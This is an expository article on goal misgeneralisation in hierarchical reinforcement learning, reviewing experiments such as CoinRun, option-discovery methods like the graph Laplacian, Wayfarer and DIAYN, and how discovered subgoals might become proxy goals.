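# Goal misgeneralisation through autonomously discovered options in reinforcement learning

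## Options, discovered subgoals and goal misgeneralisation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Most such agents choose one small action at a time. Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds longer units of behaviour, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder, which are usually formalised as options. A designer can write the options by hand. In option discovery, the agent builds them itself, typically by setting itself subgoals and learning a behaviour for each one. Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Researchers know this failure from agents without options. The question here is whether an agent that invents its own subgoals could carry one into a new environment and skilfully pursue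 it instead of the task.

### Reward, return and options

At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $S_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$. The task reward is the reward signal that defines what the designer wants the agent to achieve. A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, a sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for less:

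$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t} R_{i+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward of 10 adds about 9.1 to the return at the start if it arrives on the hundredth step, and about 6.1 if it arrives on the five-hundredth. An agent therefore gets a higher return by reaching the same reward sooner, even where nothing penalises delay.

A flat agent has only this machinery and makes a fresh choice at every step. Options add to it. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, defines an option as a triple $\langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states in which the option may start. The policy $\pi$ picks the actions while the option runs. The termination function $\beta$ gives the probability that the option stops in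 each state. An option for reaching a door might start anywhere in the room, steer towards the door, and stop with probability 1 in the doorway and 0 everywhere else. Many methods simplify this by letting every option start anywhere, and some use one fixed stopping probability for all states, such as 0.05 per step, which gives an average run of 20 steps.

The policy over options decides which option or single action to take next. Under call-and-return execution, the agent runs the chosen option until it terminates and only then chooses again. For learning purposes the whole run counts as one decision, and its reward is the discounted task reward that the agent collects along the way. If the option starts at time $t$ and lasts $\tau$ steps, that reward is the average, over all the ways the run might go, of

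$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{\tau-1} R_{t+\tau}.$$

Options can reduce hundreds of steps to a handful of decisions, which makes long tasks much easier to explore and learn. They also make the agent somewhat less flexible. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, where an agent choosing individual movements might have found the right push and jiggle.

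The same survey defines option discovery as the problem of constructing a set of options by specifying the initiation set, policy and termination function of each. This definition leaves open what makes a set good, and methods variously aim at task performance, diverse behaviour, exploration or transfer to new tasks. Many of them narrow the search by giving each option one objective, called its subgoal, and training the option with an intrinsic reward that the agent computes itself rather than receives from the environment. The agent repeatedly gathers experience, defines or revises the subgoals, trains the options and improves the policy over options. The subgoals therefore depend on whatever the training environment happened to contain, including incidental features.

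*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, a video-game-playing agent that divides the work among three neural networks. The first learns features of the agent's observations that change slowly. The second trains a pair of options for each feature, rewarding one for raising it and the other for lowering it. Points scored in the game are not part of either reward. The third network learns from the task reward when to use an option and when to take a single action.

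### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, formally defined goal misgeneralisation and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it. It occurs when an agent trained on a reward $R$ earns low reward after its environment changes, because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimise some other reward $R'$. The formal definition uses a likelihood test to decide whether the agent still acts capably, comparing its path with those of goal-directed and undirected policies. However, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward, so borderline cases come down to judgement.

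Goal misgeneralisation differs from capability failure, in which the agent earns little because it no longer acts competently towards any goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures with one agent in one simulated world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it did not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. With its view flipped upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When an "anti-expert" that always took the spheres in a wrong order replaced the expert, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. Random behaviour in this world usually earns 0 or 1, while following the anti-expert earned well below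 zero, so the agent's competence made the outcome worse.

Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be able to do the intended task in the new environment, a condition the earlier definition lacks. They provisionally count an agent as able if it would need only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. If the agent lacks that ability, they would call the result a capability failure, however purposeful the agent looks.

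In goal misgeneralisation, the agent scores badly on a correct reward. This differs from reward misspecification, where the agent scores well on the reward the designer wrote but that reward is mistaken. The sphere agent was rewarded only for visiting spheres in the correct order, and following the bot achieved this as long as the bot was an expert.

### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which ends the episode.

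During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They trained a flat agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. When they then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, dodging obstacles on the way. Moving right had earned full reward throughout training, so the agent had no incentive to learn to seek the coin itself.

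An agent that runs from left to right will touch some coins by accident, so the researchers worked out how often a policy would touch the coin if the coin were invisible to it. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), ran its own version of the experiment. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. Without the baseline, 59 per cent could suggest that the agent had half-learned the task, but the difference was only 3.63 percentage points.

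Langosco and colleagues then trained agents on mixtures of levels, varying how often the coin appeared in a random place. Random placement in just 2 per cent of training levels, about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced the misgeneralisation, and more randomisation reduced it further. Varying the coin's position helped because it separated the coin from the wall, which the original levels' wide variation in terrain and enemies had not done.

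The 2 per cent figure does not apply generally. In a companion experiment, the agent was a mouse in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to that corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The researchers also examined the two learned parts of the CoinRun agent, which was trained with PPO: an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates rose at the end of the level and barely changed with the presence of the coin, which suggests that it had learned to associate reward with the end wall. To test whether the actor had learned the same association, the researchers made the wall permeable. If it had, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but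 the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases. The actor and critic had learned different proxies for the coin, even though they were trained together on the same reward. A hierarchical agent has more separately trained parts than this flat agent, so a similar mismatch could arise in more places, but this is an inference that nobody has tested by measurement.

### Proxy goals and distinguishing levels

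"Move right" is a proxy goal: it calls for nearly the same behaviour as the task in training and for different behaviour in some new situations. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this into a classification of levels, where a level is one particular layout of the environment. Write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the same quantity under a proxy goal $\tilde R$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

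$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best achievable true return by more than a chosen constant $C$. A maze with the cheese in the usual corner is non-distinguishing, because a mouse that heads for the corner gets the cheese as fast as possible. Moving the cheese to the opposite end makes the maze distinguishing. If the cheese lies on one of two equally short routes to the corner, a corner-seeking mouse may collect it or miss it. The level still counts as distinguishing, because one proxy-optimal policy that misses the cheese is enough.

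An agent can learn that the proxy is wrong only from distinguishing levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that it may not learn this if such levels are a small enough share of training. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Real training only gets within some $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, so if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it could return the proxy-seeking policy. If a fraction $\beta$ of levels is distinguishing in deployment, that policy can lose more than $\beta C$. (This $\beta$ is not the termination function.) Their remedy, minimax regret training, uses an adversary to search for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the optimal return.

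In CoinRun, with coins placed at random in 2 per cent of levels, an agent that ignored the coin would lose at most 0.02 on this scale, and less in practice because it would hit some coins by accident. Training that stopped 2 per cent short of perfect could therefore have left the proxy in place, yet goal generalisation improved greatly. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what training can permit and leaves out inductive bias by design. Inductive bias is the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to pick up some patterns more readily than others.

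That tendency is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, then tested them on pairs of other objects. In these tests, shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did. Both teams used agents that learned from pixels with PPO. The preferences Brown and Young observed were far from random. They gave each object a single score per agent, and in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Preferences from an early stage of training often survived a second stage with a different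 target.

### Is "misgeneralisation" the right word?

Nate Soares objects to the term "goal misgeneralisation" in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023) because it suggests that an agent had the right concept and extended it badly to new cases. He argues that primates who became clever enough to invent condoms did not misapply a concept of genetic fitness, because they never had one. He also worries that the term covers two problems that need different solutions. An AI might pursue a single, slightly wrong version of what its designers intended, or it might have many unrelated drives that happened to balance out into good behaviour during training.

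Steven Byrnes replied in the post's comments that "generalisation" can be a neutral description. The agent is updated in some situations and acts in others, and whatever it does in those other situations is how it generalised. On this reading, the "mis" means only that the programmer wanted something else. Another commenter felt that the word still somewhat suggests one natural, correct way to generalise, and proposed "malgeneralization", but admitted that it might sound like malice.

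Byrnes's reading fits the definitions in use. Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally, and a proxy goal in this sense describes what an agent does. But the evidence supports Soares's point fairly well as an account of CoinRun. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs that the internal state of a CoinRun agent does not represent the coin at all, so the agent probably had no concept of a coin to misapply.

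In the same discussion, a commenter defending the definition from Langosco's team raised a different weakness, which is that extending a reward function beyond the situations the agent trained in is questionable. This is not a problem in CoinRun, where a coin is worth 10 wherever it lies. When the task is vaguer, "low task reward in a new environment" may have no settled meaning, which makes the diagnosis less certain.

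### Two ways for a hierarchy to fail

With a flat agent, we can compare the task reward with the goal that the agent's behaviour appears to serve. Discovered options add a subgoal for each option, and all of these can differ from one another. It is normal for a subgoal to differ from the task. For example, an option for reaching doorways earns its intrinsic reward at the doorway whether or not any task reward lies beyond it. If the option reaches a doorway in an unfamiliar building, it is working as designed, even when going there does not help with the task. Its intrinsic reward is not a misspecified task reward either, because nobody intended it to describe the task.

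A hierarchical agent trained on CoinRun might discover one option for reaching the coin and another for reaching the end wall. If the designer then moves the coin, the agent could fail in two ways. The coin option may still run to the wall, because that is where it always received its intrinsic reward in training. The option then pursues something other than its subgoal, which is the flat agent's failure repeated within an option, with intrinsic reward in place of task reward. Alternatively, both options may work correctly, but the policy over options keeps choosing the wall option because that choice always earned 10 points in training. The whole agent then pursues a subgoal instead of completing the task. The behaviour on screen is the same in both cases, but the repairs differ, since retraining the coin option would not help an agent that never selects it.

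The extra condition from Shah and colleagues also matters here. Suppose the agent had discovered only the wall option and could not take single actions. It would appear purposeful as it ran past the coin, but it could not do anything else, so by their definition this looks more like a capability failure.

The second kind of failure has a close parallel in a flat agent. In another game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, the agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the bottleneck. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. Keys are the sort of thing an option-discovery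 method might pick as a subgoal, but this agent had no options and came to overvalue keys from the task reward alone.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows theoretically that conflating instrumental goals with terminal ones, even slightly, can lead to severe misalignment. An environment is prone to this when the agent cannot visit the high-reward states often, but can often visit other states that have high value because of where they lead and give well below average reward themselves. Doorways and keys can fit the second description. The result does not concern options as such, so applying it to a policy over options is an extrapolation.

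A search of preprints and the wider web on 6 December 2026 found no experiment that trains an option-discovery agent and tests it for goal misgeneralisation. The newest work on how goals generalise, by Brown and Young, uses flat agents. Research on option discovery does test options in new situations, but it measures whether they still help. Lintunen and Machado report that options Wayfarer discovered in one part of a game were effective in parts it had not seen. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, recovered option-like behaviours from the internal activations of a sequence model, then tested the agent on longer strings of subgoals in new orders. They scored the agent by the share of trials in which it completed the whole string. The environments also contain coloured locations that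 are not goals, and a trial counts as a failure whether the agent got lost or walked capably to the wrong colour.

The closest safety work addresses a related problem, which is what behaviours the agent acquires. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) uses human preferences to steer discovery away from unsafe or undesirable skills. An agent trained this way could still learn a harmless skill, such as walking to the end of a corridor, that later becomes a proxy goal.

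Progress in option discovery may make the missing experiment more urgent. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) observe in *Going Beyond State-Reaching* that existing methods tend to define a subgoal by every aspect of the state, which yields options that work only in narrow regions. Such an option would probably stop working in a new environment, which would be a capability failure. Their method ties each subgoal to a few relevant features, so that the option generalises broadly. Goal misgeneralisation requires competence that carries over to a new environment, and this broad generalisation would supply it.

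## Subgoals found without the task reward

In CoinRun, the flat agent learned the wrong goal because running to the end of the level earned as much as seeking the coin. Equal reward cannot cause the same confusion when a discovery method sets subgoals without using the task reward. Two families of methods work this way. One derives subgoals from how the environment's states connect, and the other searches for behaviours that are easy to tell apart.

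### Bottleneck states

A bottleneck is a small set of states that an agent must pass through to get from one large region of the environment to another. The standard example is a doorway between two rooms. Picking up a key can be another, since it opens rooms the agent could not enter before. An option for reaching a bottleneck helps exploration because even random movement from there will often take the agent somewhere new. The usual intrinsic reward is 1 at the bottleneck and 0 everywhere else, and the option ends when the agent reaches the bottleneck.

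Most methods for finding bottlenecks treat the environment as a graph. Each state is a node, and an edge joins two states if the agent can move between them in one step. Klissarov and colleagues describe several ways of searching such a graph. Q-Cut finds the weakest set of connections whose removal would separate a start state from a goal state. Betweenness measures how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states, so a doorway scores highly because every route from one room to the other goes through it.

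Some bottleneck methods use the task, and only those based on transitions alone are independent of it. An early method, diverse density, compares successful and unsuccessful runs to find states that are common in the successful ones and rare in the others. In CoinRun, the ground beside the end wall would presumably score about as highly as the coin, because every successful training run finished there. One version of betweenness also weights each pair of states by the reward the agent can expect on the way between them.

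All of these methods scale poorly because they need an explicit graph of the states, which is impractical for an agent that plays a video game from images.

### The graph Laplacian in two rooms

Spectral methods get similar information from the eigenvectors of a matrix. A neural network can approximate these eigenvectors without listing every state. In a simple example with six states, states 1, 2 and 3 form the left room and states 4, 5 and 6 form the right room. The agent can step between any two states in the same room, and a doorway connects state 3 to state 4.

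The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for every pair of connected states and a 0 for every other pair. The matrix $D$ has each state's number of neighbours on its diagonal. The graph Laplacian is $L = D - A$:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 3 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 3 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

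An eigenvector $\mathbf{e}$ satisfies $L\mathbf{e} = \lambda\mathbf{e}$ for some number $\lambda$, its eigenvalue. It gives each state one number, so it can serve as a feature of the state. If we scale it to length 1, its eigenvalue equals the sum, over all edges, of the squared difference between the two ends:

$$\lambda = \mathbf{e}^\top L\,\mathbf{e} = \sum_{(i,j)} (e_i - e_j)^2$$

A small eigenvalue therefore means a smooth feature, one that changes little from one step to the next. The smoothest of all is constant, with an eigenvalue of 0, and carries no information. Every other eigenvector has entries that sum to zero, so it has to be positive in some states and negative in others. The sum stays small if the sign changes where few edges cross from one side to the other, and in this world that is the doorway. The second eigenvector is roughly

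$$(0.46,\ 0.46,\ 0.26,\ -0.26,\ -0.46,\ -0.46),$$

with an eigenvalue of about 0.44. It is positive throughout the left room and negative throughout the right one, and the single doorway edge accounts for 62 per cent of the sum. An eigenvector that contrasts state 1 with state 2, inside the left room, has an eigenvalue of 3. This is why the smoothest features separate weakly connected regions.

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, turned these features into options. They used a normalised version of the matrix, but the idea is the same. For each eigenvector, the agent receives an intrinsic reward for increasing the feature:

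$$r(s, s') = e[s'] - e[s]$$

An agent going from state 5 through the doorway to state 1 earns intrinsic rewards of about 0.20, 0.52 and 0.20, with the 0.52 coming from the doorway. Without discounting, the total depends only on where the agent starts and ends, so walking in circles earns nothing. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so the researchers also trained an option on the negative of each one. Here, that option would lead to the right-hand room. An option stops where no action can earn more intrinsic reward.

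In the six-state world, that place is the far side of a room, and the doorway is just crossed on the way. Machado and colleagues saw the same in a four-room grid, where the first options led into the rooms and only the fifth stopped at the entrance to a doorway.

They also measured the average number of steps an agent choosing at random would need to get from one random state to another. The first few options increased this number, because one option could undo dozens of single steps, but adding more reduced it to well below the number needed without options. Options leading only to doorways also increased it, because the agent kept walking from door to door and seldom reached the corners.

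Tomar, Ramesh and Ravindran (2019), in *Successor Options*, chose the opposite kind of subgoal. They described each state by how often, on average, the agent would go on to visit every other state. They then grouped states with similar descriptions and took the most typical state of each group as a subgoal. These subgoals lie in the middle of rooms. The averages depend on how the agent behaves while it gathers data, so the subgoals tend to fall where it already goes most often. The researchers used random movement because they had no preference about where the subgoals fell.

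### How Wayfarer discovers options

The agent can repeat the process as it learns. *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* (Kotamreddy and Machado, 2025) describes a cycle in which the agent gathers data, learns a representation, turns it into an intrinsic reward, trains an option and starts again with the new option available. *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (Klissarov and Machado, 2023) ran such a cycle with neural networks, but its agent followed options only at random, to explore. Wayfarer, which Lintunen and Machado published in October 2026, also learns how much task reward each option is likely to bring.

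Wayfarer starts by taking random actions and stores its experience in a buffer of up to a million steps. Its three networks learn from this buffer at the same time.

The representation network takes in the screen and outputs $d = 6$ numbers, which estimate the six smoothest features. Its training penalises features that change between moments close together in time, and overlap between the features, so that they don't all end up the same. The first feature is constant and the agent discards it.

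The skill network trains two options for each of the remaining features. If $u(x)$ is the value of a feature for observation $x$, and $x'$ is a later observation, the two intrinsic rewards are

$$r^{+} = u(x') - u(x), \qquad r^{-} = -\big(u(x') - u(x)\big).$$

This gives $2(d-1) = 10$ options. In practice $x'$ comes three steps after $x$. Each option can learn from any stored experience, whichever option or action produced it.

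The main network is the policy over options. It estimates the future task reward for each of 28 choices (the console's 18 joystick actions and the 10 options) and takes the one with the highest estimate. Noise in the network sometimes makes it try other choices. Once picked, an option stops with probability 0.2 at every step, so it runs for five steps on average, or about a third of a second of play.

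Wayfarer's options stop at random rather than at a particular state, so an option for raising a feature keeps trying to raise it for as long as it runs. Options rarely run for long, so Wayfarer would normally spend a whole episode on a discovered subgoal only if the main network kept choosing it. Lintunen and Machado switched termination off to see where an option led. In the detective game *Private Eye*, one option then travelled through streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes.

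The agent learns options from the data it collects, and using those options changes what data it collects next. In the six-state world, an agent that has never crossed the doorway has data only on states 1, 2 and 3. These states are all connected to each other, so no feature is smoother than the rest, and none distinguishes the two rooms. After a few chance crossings, the smoothest feature is which room the agent is in. An option trained on this feature makes crossings common, so the agent soon has plenty of data on the second room.

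Similarly, in *Private Eye*, the option for the smoothest feature began as random movement. By 6 per cent of the way through training, it led the detective to a gun needed for the case. Reaching the gun takes about 600 correct single actions.

The disadvantage is that the behaviour an option produces changes over time. Wayfarer computes intrinsic rewards from the current representation, so an option may stop producing a behaviour that once earned points. Lintunen and Machado call this one of the biggest challenges in learning the value of discovered options. Wayfarer partly avoids the problem by also learning the values of the single actions that its options take.

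### Scores on ten Atari games

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten games in which progress had been slow, using the same settings for every game. They compared it with Rainbow and IQN, which also learn from a single stream of play, and with DreamerV3, which learns from imagined experience and plays several copies of a game at once. The table gives the median score across runs after 200 million frames.

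| Game | Random play | Human | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 364 | 16,927 | 17,143 | 18,866 | 33,864 | 5,168 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 33.5 | 33.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 |
| Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | −41 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.5 | 20.1 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 172 | 39,990 | 40,468 |
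| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −14,734 | −16,085 | −29,924 | −29,730 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 2,111 | 1,867 | 5,859 | 1,870 |
| Surround | −10.0 | 6.5 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0 | 692 | 0 | 1,625 |

Wayfarer's median score was 0.69 and its mean was 0.54, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. Overall, it beat Rainbow and IQN and matched DreamerV3. Its largest gains came in games that require long exploration, such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. It did poorly in *Beam Rider*, and in *Skiing* it scored far below random play.

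To measure the options' contribution, the researchers trained a version without them, with three runs per game and 100 million frames. The full agent's score was 2.51 times as high by the median but only 1.21 times as high by the mean, so the measured benefit depends heavily on how one averages the games. Another version that used the options only for random exploration was competitive in the games that are hardest to explore but worse overall, which suggests that learning when to use an option also matters.

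After 20 per cent of training on *Pitfall!*, one of Wayfarer's options could cross a deadly puddle, and another could leap over holes and climb out when it fell in. Yet Wayfarer never achieved a positive score in the game. This isn't goal misgeneralisation, because the environment did not change, but the options had clearly become skilful at something other than scoring.

### Slow features that the agent cannot control

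Looking for slow features can go wrong because some things, such as a countdown timer or traffic crossing the screen, change slowly whatever the agent does. If a feature tracks the timer, an option may earn intrinsic reward simply because time passes.

Lintunen and Machado found an example in *Freeway*, where the agent moves up and down to cross a busy road. When they learned the features directly from the screen, the smoothest one tracked the two slowest cars. An option for this feature would earn reward as the cars moved, though the agent cannot influence them.

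Such an option would probably not be a dangerous proxy goal. If every action earns the same reward, the option has nothing to learn and will behave more or less aimlessly. One exception may be an option that loses reward with every tick of a clock, which would do best by ending the episode early, if it could. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) kept their intrinsic reward from being negative because otherwise the best policy would be to end the episode as soon as possible. For slow features, though, this is an inference from the form of the reward.

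Wayfarer counters the problem with inverse-dynamics prediction. The representation network takes two observations some steps apart and predicts the first action the agent took between them. Knowing the agent's position helps with this prediction, but knowing where the cars were does not. The prediction and the smooth features share an encoder, the part of the network that processes the screen, so training encourages the encoder to keep information about what the agent affects. With this addition, the smoothest feature in *Freeway* tracked the agent's vertical position. The main network has its own encoder and can still take the traffic into account when choosing actions.

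Inverse-dynamics prediction removes only subgoals based on features the agent can't control. A feature can be fully under the agent's control and still have little to do with the task. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Wayfarer's learned features responded to keys, doors, skulls, laser gates and parts of the on-screen status display. These often change when the agent makes progress, so they are reasonable places to look for subgoals. But the flat agent of Langosco and colleagues came to overvalue keys, and inverse-dynamics prediction would not filter keys out, because the agent's actions determine whether it picks them up.

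### Skills that are easy to tell apart

The second family of methods does without a graph. Eysenbach and colleagues' method, DIAYN, trains a set of skills, which are options under another name. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a skill $z$ at random and follows it throughout. A second network, the discriminator, sees the states the agent visits and estimates which skill it is using. The intrinsic reward is

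$$r_z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z),$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill in the first place. With four equally likely skills, a state that gives the skill away completely earns $\log 4$, or about 1.39. A state that reveals nothing earns 0. The subgoal of each skill is therefore to reach states that the other skills don't.

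The full objective uses mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty itself is entropy, written $\mathcal{H}$. With $S$ for the state, $A$ for the action and $Z$ for the skill, the objective of Eysenbach and colleagues simplifies to

$$I(S;Z) + \mathcal{H}(A \mid S, Z), \qquad \text{where } I(S;Z) = \mathcal{H}(Z) - \mathcal{H}(Z \mid S).$$

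DIAYN maximises the entropy $\mathcal{H}(Z)$ by fixing in advance that the agent draws all skills equally often. Lowering $\mathcal{H}(Z \mid S)$ makes the skill easier to infer from the state. The term $\mathcal{H}(A \mid S, Z)$ rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. This pushes the skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly near the states another skill visits would soon be mistaken for it.

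A simulated two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over without any task reward. In two classic control problems, balancing a pendulum and driving an underpowered car up a hill, several skills learned the same way solved the task. Such a skill matches the task in the training environment by coincidence, and it could fail at the task in a different environment.

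Eysenbach and colleagues also worked out that, in a simple grid, the objective is highest when the skills divide the states evenly and each skill moves around within its own part. Random movement near a border can carry one skill into another's part, so shorter borders are better and the division tends to fall at a bottleneck. In the six-state world, two skills would probably cover one room each, much as the two options from the Laplacian do.

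The method's main weakness is that very small differences can be enough to identify a skill, so ten ways of standing still would satisfy the objective if the discriminator could tell them apart. According to *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* (2022), DIAYN and a related method, DADS, can satisfy their objectives in complex environments using only a few of the many state variables. *COLLIE* (2026) adds that maximising mutual information does not by itself encourage exploration and may produce static behaviours.

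### Diversity methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have tried to fix this in several ways. One is to write mutual information as $\mathcal{H}(S) - \mathcal{H}(S \mid Z)$, where the first term directly rewards visiting a wide range of states. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) adds human guidance to methods that use this form. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) keeps the original form of mutual information but uses separate discriminators for different parts of a robot's observations, so that each part has its own intrinsic reward.

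*Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) distinguishes mutual-information methods from a second class that rewards distance. The leading example of that class is METRA, which Seohong Park, Oleh Rybkin and Sergey Levine introduced in 2024. It learns features $\phi(s)$ that can move by at most 1 between neighbouring states, and rewards a skill $z$ for moving them in its own direction:

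$$r_z(s, s') = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)^\top z$$

To get a high reward, the skill has to reach states many steps away, so standing still in a distinctive pose is no longer enough. This reward is very similar to the Laplacian reward, since both reward change in a slowly varying feature. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that completely random behaviour cannot maximise a reward of this kind, because then the skill would not affect what the agent does.

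Skills of this sort can depend heavily on where the agent learned them. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) trained skills for a simulated humanoid that always started from the same spot, then froze them and trained a controller to choose among them to reach random goals. With skills learned by METRA, the humanoid succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts from the usual starting position and 4 per cent from random ones. The same METRA skill no longer produced a consistent path when the starting position changed, which looks like a capability failure in the skills themselves.

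Park and colleagues addressed this by withholding from the skill policy information that $\phi$ already captures, such as absolute position. They also relabelled old experience as the meanings of skills drifted, and together these changes raised the two figures to 83 and 68 per cent. Withholding this information also helped when a four-legged robot faced backgrounds it had not seen. Against plain colours, the robot kept 81 per cent of its original coverage of the environment, compared with 41 per cent when the information was not withheld.

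Much recent work has stopped relying on diversity alone. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) argues that mutual information mainly helps organise behaviours into a controllable set, and something else has to make them useful. The paper uses competitive games for this, while the other methods it examines use human motion or explicit task rewards. The mutual information objective has also spread beyond robots and games, and *UpSkill* (2026) applies it to language models to get structured variety in their answers. As researchers add guidance to make behaviours useful, however, they give up some of the independence from the task that made these subgoals immune to its accidental correlates.

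### How much protection this gives

The immunity covers only the definition of the subgoal. The policy over options is still trained on the task reward and can learn to select the wrong option. In Wayfarer, the task reward also indirectly affects the subgoals, because the main network controls where the agent goes and the representation network learns from what the agent observes there. If points draw the agent to one part of a game, most of the data for learning new features will come from that part.

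A method that ignores the reward may still find the proxy. A single CoinRun level is roughly a long strip, and on a strip the smoothest non-constant feature of the Laplacian rises steadily from one end to the other. The first two options would therefore be something like "go right" and "go left". "Go right" is the proxy that the flat agent learned from the reward, but here it would come from the shape of the level alone. Nothing would single out the coin in the same way, because touching it ends the episode and leads to no further states. This argument follows from the mathematics of the Laplacian, and an experiment would have to confirm that a neural network trained on CoinRun's images behaves the same way.

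That experiment would be harder to run on the original 100,000 levels because the agent cannot walk from one level to another, so the levels form separate pieces of the graph. The Laplacian then has one eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 0 for each piece, and the smoothest features only identify which level the agent is in. These features never change during an episode, so options based on them would earn no intrinsic reward. Inverse-dynamics prediction might help, since the agent does not control which level it is in. A simpler first test would train the agent in one large environment with the coin in a fixed place, then move the coin.

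## Subgoals shaped by the task reward

A discovery method that ignores the task reward cannot distinguish useful subgoals from useless ones. Using the reward makes the options more relevant to the task, but coincidences in training, such as the coin's fixed place beside the end wall in CoinRun, can then influence them too. Methods differ in where they use the reward, which affects both what a coincidence can distort and what later experience can correct.

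### Options trained on the task return

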